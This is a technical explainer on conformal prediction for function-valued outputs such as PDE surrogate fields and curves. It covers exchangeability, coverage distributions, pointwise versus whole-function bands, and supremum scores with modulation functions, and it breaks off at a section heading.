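# Conformal prediction for function-valued outputs

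## What conformal prediction guarantees, and what changes when the output is a function

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single prediction into a prediction set, a collection of candidate answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, say 90%. The model's errors on examples held out of training determine the size of the set. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Gammerman and colleagues. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out its theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The method makes very few assumptions. The model may be poor, the data may follow any distribution, and the held-out examples may be few.

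Most introductions to conformal prediction use examples in which a model predicts one number or one label. In physics and engineering, the output is often a function, such as the temperature at every point of a circuit board, the pressure throughout a porous rock, or the swirl of a fluid over the next ten time steps. Numerical programs can calculate these functions slowly by solving equations, and trained neural networks can approximate them in a fraction of the time. A user who replaces the numerical program with a network wants to know how far off the result may be, everywhere at once or at least over most of the domain. The reasoning behind the guarantee is the same for a function as for a number, but it is easier to follow for a number.

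### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model f̂ predicts a battery's peak temperature y from its operating conditions x. Split conformal prediction is the commonly used version of the method. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) credits it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then freeze it.
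2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), one number that grows as the candidate answer y disagrees more with the model's prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f̂(x)|.
3. Compute the score of each of n held-out cases, the calibration set. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Sort them and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the failure probability the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call the result q̂.
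5. For a new input x, keep every candidate y whose score s(x, y) is at most q̂.

When the score is the absolute error, step 5 gives the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the half-width q̂ is the second-largest of the 19 errors. If that error is 3 degrees, every future interval extends 3 degrees on either side of the prediction.

When n is too small for the chosen α, k exceeds n and there is no k-th smallest score. The convention is then to set q̂ to infinity, so that the set contains every possible answer (Wang, Gang and Deng, 2026, *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*). A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases at α = 0.1 and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

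A constant margin is crude if the model's errors are larger on some inputs than on others. One remedy is to train a function σ̂(x) to estimate the size of the error, and to use the score |y − f̂(x)| / σ̂(x). The interval becomes f̂(x) ± q̂ σ̂(x), which is wider where σ̂ is larger. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the truth, is at least 1 − α under either score, but efficiency, meaning how small the sets are at a given coverage, depends on the score. An inaccurate model or a badly chosen σ̂ makes the intervals wider but doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee. For this reason Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

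### Why the new case falls inside

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary values that are (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The values are dependent because they tend to differ, but swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution.

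Assume that the n calibration cases and the new case are jointly exchangeable. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the new case's score at its true answer, a number the user does not know. The same frozen function produced all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. If no two of them are equal, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among them is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to n + 1.

The true answer lies in the prediction set when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, that is, when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. If the rank is at most k, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, and the k-th smallest lies above it. If the rank is k + 1 or more, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the set misses. The probability of a hit is therefore

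P(the set contains the true answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the inequality follows from the way step 4 defines k. The n + 1 in that definition, which looks like a fussy correction, is there because the new case takes a place in the ranking. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly large once n is in the hundreds. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, derive the exact value for random functions in the form 1 − ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1), where the brackets now mean rounding down. It is the same number as k/(n + 1).

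The argument holds whether y is a number, a label, an image or a curve, provided that s(x, y) is a number.

Exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores only if whatever shapes the score is fixed before calibration or treats all n + 1 cases alike. In practice, users most easily go wrong here. Suppose an analyst tries twenty scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the narrowest interval. The analyst chose that score because it happened to be small on those n cases, and the new case had no part in the choice. The new case's score will therefore tend to rank higher than it would by chance, and coverage can fall below 1 − α. Computing the scores on the training data is a worse version of the same mistake, since a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones.

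Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, meets the condition by treating all cases symmetrically. For each candidate answer y, the user adds (x, y) to the data, refits the model on all n + 1 cases with a procedure that ignores their order, and checks whether y looks ordinary. This uses the data more fully, but refitting for every candidate is infeasible for a large neural network, and even more so when the candidates are functions.

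The split version meets the condition by fixing every part of the score before using the calibration data. For functions, this includes the error estimate, any smoothing applied to it, the grid, and any basis used to compress the output. For example, Wang and colleagues divide each error by an estimate of its size, and they set a floor under that estimate to avoid dividing by nearly zero. They compute the floor from the training examples alone, as a tenth of the median estimate. Their score is therefore a fixed function given the training data, and the rank argument applies unchanged.

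### Coverage for the one calibration set in hand

The probability 1 − α is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. A user has only one calibration set, which fixes q̂, and the coverage with that q̂ is a little above or below 1 − α.

For independent cases without ties in their scores, the distribution of that coverage is known exactly. The coverage is F(q̂), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the scores. Applying F to the n calibration scores gives independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk.

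Take n = 500 and α = 0.1. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 450.9, so k = 451, and the average coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%. The coverage given one calibration set follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, whose standard deviation is

√(451 × 50 / (501² × 502)) ≈ 0.0134,

about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of calibration sets of this size have a true coverage between 87% and 92.5%, and almost half fall short of 90%, if mostly by little. With 50 calibration cases the standard deviation is 4.1 points, and with 5,000 it is 0.4. Someone who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence in the particular set at hand can use a slightly larger score as the threshold. For n = 500 that is the 462nd smallest in place of the 451st.

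The same law holds when the outputs are functions. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, prove it for a band around a predicted field, where success means that the band contains the true field on a required share of the domain. They then tested it on a problem of flow through a porous medium, again with 500 calibration functions and α = 0.1. They reshuffled the calibration and test functions 3,000 times, recalibrated each time, and measured the coverage on 1,000 test functions. The spread of the measured coverage closely matched the prediction.

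A finite test batch adds more noise to the measured coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of this coverage, a Beta-binomial, which approaches the Beta law as the test batch grows. With 500 calibration and 1,000 test cases, its standard deviation is about 1.6 points. Reported coverages of 88%, 90.1% and 92% are all within ordinary variation for such an experiment, so none of them shows that the method has failed or worked unusually well.

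### Averages over inputs

A guarantee of this kind is marginal, meaning it averages over new inputs as well as over calibration sets. If a model is accurate on four inputs in five, the prediction sets might contain the truth 95% of the time on those inputs and 70% of the time on the rest, for 90% overall. Someone whose battery runs in the conditions where the model is less accurate gets only 70% coverage. That person would prefer conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 1 − α for each input x separately.

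If the inputs fall into a few groups fixed in advance, conditional coverage is easy to achieve for each group. The user computes a separate q̂ from each group's calibration cases, so each threshold is based on fewer cases. For inputs that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful procedure can have conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data.

Let x be any input and y any candidate answer. Suppose we alter the true distribution of the data slightly, so that a draw returns exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. Under the altered distribution, x always comes with the answer y, so a procedure with conditional coverage must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n cases contains the planted pair with probability at most nε, and otherwise it follows the true distribution. The procedure must therefore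 include y under the true distribution too, with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Letting ε shrink to zero shows that every candidate answer belongs to the set at x with probability at least 1 − α.

For real-valued answers, the expected length of such a set is infinite. It does no better than a procedure that ignores the data and returns all possible answers with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise. This holds even when the actual data are smooth and well behaved, because a procedure that is valid for all distributions gives uninformative sets for every distribution in which no single input has positive probability. When the input is a random function, such as a randomly drawn map of rock permeability, the same input practically never occurs twice, so the theorem applies.

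A score with a good error estimate can still make coverage approximately even across inputs, because it widens the prediction set where the model is weak. However, the proof of coverage does not guarantee how even the coverage will be.

### Surrogates, neural operators and grids

These functions mostly come from partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. A numerical solver approximates the solution on a fine grid, and a single run may take minutes or hours. A surrogate is a model trained on the solver's solutions to replace it, and it produces new solutions in a small fraction of the time.

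An ordinary neural network maps a list of numbers to a list of numbers. A neural operator maps a function to a function, for instance a permeability map to a pressure field. DeepONet, one well-known design, processes the input function in one sub-network and the output location in another, and combines the two. The Fourier neural operator, or FNO, works on the whole field at once. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, writes one of its layers as

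v_next = σ(W v + 𝓕⁻¹(R · 𝓕(v)) + b).

Here v is the current function and 𝓕 splits it into waves of different frequencies. The learned weights R multiply the lowest frequencies, the layer drops the others, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the result back into a function. W is a learned linear map that acts at each point separately, b is a constant shift, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Because the weights are tied to frequencies rather than grid points, the same trained network can take inputs on a coarser or finer grid.

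Five equations serve as test problems below. In them, ∇ is the gradient and Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in space.

- **Darcy flow**, −∇·(a∇u) = f, gives the steady pressure u of a fluid seeping through a medium whose permeability a varies from place to place. Steady heat conduction has the same form, with conductivity in place of permeability.
- **Poisson's equation**, −Δu = f, is Darcy flow with the permeability constant and equal to one.
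- **Burgers' equation**, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x², is a one-dimensional model of a moving fluid in which steep fronts form, ν being the viscosity.
- **The heat equation**, ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x², describes heat spreading along a rod. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, use it to show how exchangeability breaks down between earlier and later times.
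- **The Navier–Stokes equations** govern the flow of fluids. In two dimensions, for the vorticity ω (the local rate of spin), they read ∂ω/∂t + v·∇ω = νΔω + f, where v is the velocity and f an outside force.

In data from such equations, the randomness usually comes from the inputs, because the solver is deterministic and always computes the same pressure from the same permeability map. Exchangeability is therefore an assumption about how the calibration and future inputs arise. It holds by construction if the same random generator produces both. If an engineer calibrates on randomly generated maps and then applies the surrogate to a real oil field, the assumption requires the field's permeability map to follow the same distribution as the generated ones.

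A computer stores a function by discretising it into finitely many numbers, either its values at M grid points or a list of coefficients. Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025) include this step in the problem statement of *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, where the output function becomes a long vector of values at finely spaced points. In the fluid problem of Wang and colleagues, one output is ten future snapshots on a 64 × 64 grid, or 40,960 numbers.

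A theorem about those 40,960 numbers covers the function's values at the grid points, but not between them. A neural operator can predict on a finer grid, but the guarantee does not extend to that grid. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier fixed-mesh method, whose coverage holds if the test mesh is part of the calibration mesh but is not guaranteed for the underlying function. Stent and Boullé acknowledge the same restriction for the grid version of their own result.

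Large grids can also lead people to overcount their data. Five hundred calibration functions on a 60 × 60 grid contain 1.8 million errors, but they are still only 500 cases, because the functions are exchangeable with one another and the points within a function are not. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, and some places, such as the area around a heat source, are harder to predict in every function. Chin pools the errors from all pixels and all calibration functions, takes one threshold from the pool, and asserts that coverage then holds at each location. This is wrong, because the new error will exceed the pooled threshold more often than α at a hard location and less often at an easy one. A pooled threshold controls the average share of covered points, taken over functions and locations together.

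### Three meanings of coverage

Suppose the prediction set is a band with a lower and an upper limit at each point t of the domain, and let u be the true function. Then "the band covers the truth with probability 90%" can mean at least three things.

- **Pointwise coverage**: at any given point t, the value u(t) lies between the limits with probability at least 1 − α.
- **Partial coverage**: with probability at least 1 − α, the values u(t) lie between the limits on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the domain. The spatial tolerance γ is the share of the domain where the band may miss.
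- **Whole-function coverage**: with probability at least 1 − α, the value u(t) lies between the limits at every point at once.

A band with whole-function coverage also has the other two kinds, since a band that contains the entire function contains it at each point. Its coverage of those two kinds is usually above the target level. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) reports a simulation with estimated survival curves in which bands built to contain the whole curve 95% of the time contained it at individual time points 98 to 100% of the time.

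Coverage at each point does not imply coverage of the whole function. If the errors at 1,000 grid points are independent and the limits at each point hold 90% of the time, the chance that all 1,000 values lie within their limits is 0.9 to the power 1,000, about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Even with ten independent points, the chance is only 35%. *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024), a study of hip and knee movement, attributes this to the multiple testing problem.

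Real surrogates do not make independent errors at neighbouring points. If a predicted pressure is too high at one place, it is probably too high a millimetre away. In the extreme case of dependence, the error is the same at all 1,000 points, and the band either contains the whole function or misses it everywhere. In an intermediate case, the grid splits into ten independent blocks of 100 points, and the error is constant within each block. Pointwise coverage is 90% in both of these cases and when all the errors are independent, but the probability that the band contains the whole function differs greatly.

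| Errors at 1,000 points | Coverage at each point | Chance that at least 90% of points are covered | Chance that all points are covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 53% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Ten independent blocks | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Identical everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A pointwise coverage rate therefore barely constrains the chance that the limits hold everywhere, and it constrains partial coverage only loosely. If the limits miss at a share β of the points on average, then by Markov's inequality the chance that they miss on more than a share γ of the domain is at most β/γ. For β = γ = 0.1 the bound is 1, which is uninformative. To guarantee coverage of 90% of the domain with 90% probability from this bound alone, the user would need limits that hold 99% of the time at each point.

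A method can report 90% coverage by counting covered grid points even when almost every true field leaves the band somewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024), by Gopakumar and colleagues, lists among its method's limits that coverage does not hold jointly across the domain. Whether this is a problem depends on the use. An engineer checking that no part of a battery overheats needs the band to cover the whole field, because one hot spot can start a fire, but someone estimating the total flow through a rock can tolerate a few places where the band misses.

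Covering a whole function requires a wider band than covering each point separately. With independent, normally distributed errors, limits that hold 90% of the time at a single point extend 1.64 standard deviations from the prediction. To hold at all 1,000 grid points at once 90% of the time, they must extend 3.88 standard deviations. The extra width is smaller when the errors are correlated, and zero when they are identical at every point. Stent and Boullé object to whole-function bands because such a band must accommodate the worst location on the grid, and on a hard problem it may be too wide to be informative.

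Another way to cover M points simultaneously is to calibrate each one separately at the stricter failure probability α/M, so that the chance of a miss anywhere is at most α. This Bonferroni correction is valid, but it ignores the correlation between points and needs a very large calibration set. With M = 1,000 and α = 0.1, each point has a failure probability of 0.0001, and a finite threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration functions. With 500, every threshold would be infinite.

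Conformal prediction avoids this by reducing each function to one score before ranking, and the choice of score determines the kind of coverage. Using the error at one chosen point gives coverage at that point. Using the 1 − γ quantile of the error over the domain gives partial coverage, and using the largest error over the domain gives a band with whole-function coverage. In each case, 500 calibration functions yield 500 scores, k is 451 at α = 0.1, and the proof is the same as for a single-number output.

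## Bands around curves: projections and the largest pointwise error

Functional data analysis is the branch of statistics in which each observation is a whole curve, such as a child's rate of growth from age 4 to 18 or the voltage trace of a firing neuron. Statisticians in this field developed two ways to reduce a curve to one score. The first summarises the curve by a few coefficients and scores how common that combination is. The second takes the largest error anywhere on the domain. Neither needs a neural network, but the second also applies to learned surrogates almost unchanged.

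### A few coefficients in place of a curve

Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013), in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, study a problem with no input x and no trained model. They have n curves from one unknown distribution and want a set that contains the next curve with probability at least 1 − α.

Any conformal set of functions yields a band whose limits at each point t are the lowest and highest values that any function in the set reaches there. Whenever the new curve belongs to the set, it lies between these limits at every t, so the band has whole-function coverage. But the set is defined by a condition on whole functions, so finding its extremes at each t may be infeasible. The score determines whether the limits can be computed and how far apart they are.

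The simplest score is the curve's largest absolute value, sup|X(t)|, where sup (the supremum, or least upper bound) can be read as the maximum for the curves here. It gives a valid band from −q̂ to q̂ at every t, but Lei and colleagues reject this band as usually too wide to be useful. For curves that stay near 100, it would run from below −100 to above 100.

For vectors, a better choice is to measure *conformity* by the probability density, since the region where the density is highest holds a given probability in the least volume. *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (2011) calls the density the best way to order the points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for regression. If the density estimate becomes accurate as the data grow, scoring by it gives prediction sets with the smallest average size among those with marginal coverage.

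Functions have no density in the sense of probability per unit of volume, because ordinary volume does not extend to infinitely many dimensions. Halving the sides of a p-dimensional cube divides its volume by 2ᵖ, so the smaller cube's share of the larger one shrinks to zero as p grows without limit. Lei and colleagues therefore left open the question of the best score for functions. Diquigiovanni and colleagues ran into the same problem eight years later and gave up on finding a scale that minimises the expected size of the band for every distribution.

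Lei and colleagues got round the missing density by projecting the curves onto a few fixed shapes.

1. Split the curves in half. Use one half to choose p basis functions φ₁, …, φₚ, for instance the shapes along which the curves vary most (their functional principal components).
2. Replace each curve X by its coefficients ξⱼ = ∫ X(t) φⱼ(t) dt.
3. Fit a probability density f̂ to the coefficients from that same half.
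4. Evaluate f̂ at the coefficients of each curve in the other half, and find a level λ that all but a share α of these values reach.
5. Keep every coefficient vector ξ with f̂(ξ) ≥ λ, turn these vectors back into curves, and read off the limits at each t.

Here a high score means that a curve is similar to the others, so the prediction set contains the curves with high scores. The rank argument is otherwise the same.

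Step 5 is easy only if the region f̂(ξ) ≥ λ has a convenient shape. Lei and colleagues use a mixture of K Gaussian densities for f̂. If a sum of K weighted densities reaches λ, at least one term reaches λ/K, so the region lies inside a union of K ellipsoids. For an ellipsoid with centre μ, shape matrix Σ and radius r, the limits at t are

μ·φ(t) ± r √(φ(t)ᵀ Σ φ(t)),

where φ(t) is the vector of basis values at t. The result is a band with up to K strands, and with probability at least 1 − α the projected curve stays within a single strand from start to finish. The coverage holds even if the curves are nothing like a Gaussian mixture.

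Lei and colleagues tried this on 1,000 voltage recordings from electrodes in the motor cortex of a macaque reaching for targets. Each neuron tends to produce a spike of characteristic shape, so a band with several strands suits the data. With two coefficients and three mixture components, the band contained 916 of the 1,000 recordings. That count includes the recordings used to fit the mixture, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new curves. On 1,200 curves from three spoken phonemes, two mixture components overlapped heavily and the λ/K bound was too loose. They therefore replaced the sum of the component densities with the largest of them, which makes the region exactly a union of ellipsoids. The resulting band covered 90.5% of the curves.

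The guarantee applies only to the projected curve. The two coefficients keep the broad shape and drop everything else, so the actual curve can leave the band wherever the dropped part is large. This hardly matters for sorting neurons by spike shape, but it matters a great deal for a surrogate. Methods that compress a surrogate's errors this way need a separate allowance for what the compression drops.

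Splitting the data saves computation and also keeps the prediction set bounded here. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest of several cluster centres. Full conformal prediction refits the centres for each candidate, so a candidate far enough from all the data gets its own centre and a score of zero. The set includes every such candidate and is therefore unbounded. When the centres come from a separate half of the data, a distant candidate cannot move them, and the set stays bounded once n exceeds 2/α.

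### Pseudo-densities and clusters of curves

Lei and colleagues also used conformal sets to explore data without drawing a band. They score a curve u by the pseudo-density

p̂(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(d(u, Xᵢ)/h),

where d is a distance between curves, K is a function that is largest at zero, and h sets how near a curve must be to count. The value is high when many observed curves lie close to u. It isn't a true density, but it puts curves in order, and an ordering is all that conformal prediction requires.

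The resulting set of functions is valid, but the band obtained from it is infinitely wide if d is the usual square root of the integrated squared difference. Adding a very tall, very narrow spike to a typical curve barely changes this distance, so at every t the set contains functions with arbitrarily large values.

The set still ranks the observed curves by how typical they are. For the neuron recordings, the curves that drop out of the set at small α are anomalies, mostly irregular in shape, and those that remain at α = 0.5 show the common shape of each group. Clusters form when any two remaining curves within a chosen distance are linked, and raising α from 0 to 1 removes the atypical curves that bridge them. The neuron data split at α of about 0.08 and again at about 0.24, leaving three groups, and a subtler division appears at 0.79. Other settings of h and the linking distance gave a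 different cluster tree, though still with three main branches.

### The largest pointwise error as the score

Diquigiovanni and colleagues chose a score whose conformal set is already a band. Let g(t) be the prediction, which in their first paper is simply the mean of the training curves, and let s(t) be a positive function that they call the modulation function. The score of a candidate curve y is

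S(y) = sup over t of |y(t) − g(t)| / s(t).

This supremum score improves on the plain one by measuring the distance from a prediction instead of from zero and by allowing larger errors where s is larger.

Let q̂ be the usual k-th smallest calibration score. A candidate belongs to the set when S(y) ≤ q̂. The largest of a collection of numbers is at most q̂ exactly when every one of them is, so the condition is equivalent to |y(t) − g(t)| ≤ q̂ s(t) for every t. The prediction set therefore consists of all functions that stay between

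g(t) − q̂ s(t) and g(t) + q̂ s(t)

over the whole domain. Nobody has to search for the extremes, and the computing time beyond the prediction and the scale grows in proportion to the number of calibration curves. The rank argument gives the set coverage of at least 1 − α, and because the set is the band, this is whole-function coverage. Only the shape of s matters. Doubling s everywhere halves every score and halves q̂, which leaves the band where it was.

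A prediction set that isn't a band may be smaller, but it is hard to draw. Suppose the domain has only two points and the set is a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (0.5, 0.5). A plot shows a range from 0 to 1 at each point. But a curve with the value 1 at the first point belongs to the set only if its value at the second is exactly 0.5, which the plot doesn't show. The plot shows the disc's envelope, the unit square, whose area is about a quarter larger. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of its enclosing cube, so the envelope is about 400 times as large as the original set. A band can be drawn exactly, but it doesn't account for how errors at different points are related.

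### Joining intervals built one point at a time

An analyst could instead calibrate each point t separately and join the intervals into a band. This band is never wider than the one from the supremum score, because each calibration curve's scaled error at t is at most that curve's largest scaled error. The k-th smallest scaled error at t is therefore at most q̂, the k-th smallest of the suprema.

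The joined band guarantees only pointwise coverage. *FARCH* (2026), a study of prediction bands for daily electricity load, reports coverage of whole days as well as single half-hours, because grid operators use a day's 48 half-hourly values as one trajectory for scheduling and reserves. In operator learning, *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* (2025) reports whole-function, average pointwise and partial coverage for the same band, with a spatial tolerance of 10%.

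A simulation by Diquigiovanni and colleagues shows how far whole-function coverage can fall. They compared their method with a band that joins the pointwise 5% and 95% quantiles of the observed curves, with a target of containing 90% of new curves. They used three kinds of simulated data: curves with equal variability everywhere, curves with low variability in the middle of the domain, and the second kind with some outlying curves added. Given 18 observed curves, the quantile band contained 41%, 5% and 5% of new curves respectively. Given 1,998, it contained 67%, 23% and 24%, still well below the target.

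The supremum bands contained between 89.7% and 91.0% of new curves on average for every sample size and kind of curve. Coverage for a bootstrap method, which estimates the band by resampling, ranged from 86.5% to 93.2%. Bands based on how central each curve is among the others covered 15% of new curves with 18 low-variability curves and 97% with 1,998.

Coverage still varied considerably from one small sample to the next. With 18 curves, nine of them for calibration, its standard deviation was between 8 and 9 percentage points, close to the 9 points predicted by the Beta law. Under that law, the average coverage is exactly 90%, but about one calibration set in seven leaves the true coverage below 80%.

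### Nine calibration curves by hand

Suppose a surrogate predicts a battery's temperature at four times, and nine calibration runs give the absolute errors below, in degrees. From errors on the training runs, the analyst estimates that the surrogate is typically off by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees at these times, and also tries those numbers as the scale s(t).

| Run | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Largest error | Largest error ÷ scale |
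|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

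At α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. With a constant scale, the threshold is 3.0, from run 9, and the band extends 3 degrees either side of the prediction at all four times. No run was off by more than half a degree at time 1, so the band there is six times as wide as needed to cover all nine runs.

With the varying scale, run 8 has the largest score, 1.6. Multiplying it by the scale at each time gives half-widths of 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 degrees. The average half-width falls from 3.0 to 1.6 degrees, and the band is slightly wider than before only at time 4. Both bands contain the whole new curve with probability exactly 9/10.

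Calibrating each time separately uses the largest error in each column as the half-width, which gives 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.0, an average of about 1.5. A new run falls outside the joined band exactly when it has the largest error of all ten runs (itself and the nine calibration runs) at one or more of the four times. Because the ten runs are exchangeable, the probability of this is the expected number of different runs that have the largest error at some time, divided by ten. Among the nine calibration runs, three (5, 8 and 9) have the largest error at some time. If the ten runs behave similarly, the new curve leaves the band about 30% of the time, so whole-function coverage is near 70%. On a long domain with rapidly varying errors, nearly every run would have the largest error somewhere, and coverage would be close to zero.

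The scale s(t) must not come from the calibration runs. If it were the largest error in each column of the same example, every calibration run would have a score of at most 1, the threshold would be 1, and the band would be the same as the joined one, with coverage of about 70%. The ten scores would no longer be exchangeable, because the new run had no part in setting the scale.

### Choosing the scale

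A scale fixed in advance affects only the size of the band, which Diquigiovanni and colleagues measure by the area between the upper and lower limits. They compare a constant scale, the standard deviation of the training curves at each t, and their own scale, the trimmed maximum. The trimmed maximum is the largest error at each t after removing the share α of training curves with the largest errors.

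The argument for it starts from an idealised version that uses the calibration curves to set the scale. Let m(t) be the largest error at t among the calibration curves whose largest errors are at most the constant-scale threshold q̂. With m as the scale, each of these curves has a score of at most 1. Every other curve has a score above 1, because its largest error exceeds q̂ and m never does. The new threshold is therefore 1, and the half-width at t is m(t). With the constant scale, the half-width at every t is the maximum of m. The new band's area therefore cannot be larger, and it is strictly smaller unless m is constant.

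This idealised band isn't valid, as the hand example shows. Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove that the valid version, computed from training curves, converges to the same band as both halves of the data grow, provided the prediction g converges. The trimmed maximum therefore gives a band that is asymptotically no wider than the constant scale's. They also prove that the idealised version gives a narrower band than any different scale that is no larger than m where the dropped curves peak. Neither result shows that the trimmed maximum is the best scale overall, and in simulations it often is not.

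| Simulated curves | Training + calibration | Constant | Standard deviation | Trimmed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variability | 9 + 9 | 8.11 | 10.09 | 11.64 |
| Equal variability | 999 + 999 | 7.06 | 7.07 | 7.13 |
| Low variability in the middle | 9 + 9 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| Low variability in the middle | 999 + 999 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| The same, with outliers | 9 + 9 | 0.246 | 0.448 | 0.505 |
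| The same, with outliers | 999 + 999 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.131 |

The figures are average areas over 500 repetitions. With nine training curves, the constant scale gives the smallest area in all three settings, since nine curves are too few to estimate where the variability lies. With 999, scaling by the standard deviation cuts the area by 15% when variability is lower in the middle. That gain disappears when about 6% of the curves are outliers, because they inflate the standard deviation in the region where most curves are tightly bunched. The trimmed maximum keeps a small advantage because it drops those curves before taking the maximum.

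The choice of scale also affects band width on real data. Diquigiovanni and colleagues built 50% bands for the growth rates of 54 girls and 39 boys from the Berkeley Growth Study. The boys' growth spurts come at different ages, which makes their curves highly variable around age 13. For boys, the average width was 3.33 with a constant scale, 3.11 with the standard deviation and 2.69 with the trimmed maximum. For girls, the widths were 2.90, 3.24 and 2.81, so the standard deviation gave wider bands than the constant scale. Because growth rates cannot be negative, they also cut off the part of each band below zero, which does not reduce coverage.

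### Regression and several output functions

A surrogate has an input and often several outputs, such as the two components of a velocity. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*, extend the score to both. The prediction becomes μ̂ⱼ(x)(t), the estimate of the j-th output function at input x, and the score is the largest scaled error over all t and all outputs j:

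S(x, y) = max over j, sup over t, of |yⱼ(t) − μ̂ⱼ(x)(t)| / sⱼ(t).

The band for output j is μ̂ⱼ(x)(t) ± q̂ sⱼ(t), with one q̂ for all outputs. Without the separate scales sⱼ, an output measured in large units would set the band width for the rest.

The bands can keep their coverage even when the regression model is wrong. In simulations with 5,000 repetitions per setting, Diquigiovanni and colleagues fitted models that left out relevant inputs, included irrelevant ones or had the wrong functional form. Coverage stayed between 89.3% and 90.7% in all cases, even with nine calibration examples.

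They also tested calibrating a separate 90% whole-function band for each of two outputs. If the errors of the two outputs are independent, the chance that both bands hold is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the simulations gave 80% to 82%. When the two outputs shared the same errors over half the domain, both bands held 83% to 86% of the time. The joint score gave about 90% in both cases. This is a smaller version of the undercoverage that comes from calibrating each point separately.

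Diquigiovanni and colleagues predicted the rates at which people picked up and dropped off shared bicycles near Milan's cathedral, hour by hour, over 41 days in early 2016. One Monday in the training set had unusually few morning drop-offs, and that day alone made the standard-deviation band for drop-offs very wide in the morning but did not affect the trimmed-maximum band. Exchangeability is doubtful here because consecutive days are a time series, and the researchers name dependent data as a subject for later work. Exchangeability is also doubtful in *Conformal prediction for functional Ordinary kriging* (2024), which puts modulated bands around a curve predicted at one location from curves measured at others, because neighbouring locations tend to have similar curves.

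A recent application in robotics needs only the upper limit of the band. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of failure throughout a robot's task. Each successful run gives one risk curve. The method uses about 30% of these curves to compute the average and a trimmed-maximum scale, and the rest to calibrate the upper limit. The monitor raises an alarm if the risk ever crosses this limit. Whole-function coverage suits this monitor because even one crossing during a successful run causes a false alarm.

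### The price of the supremum

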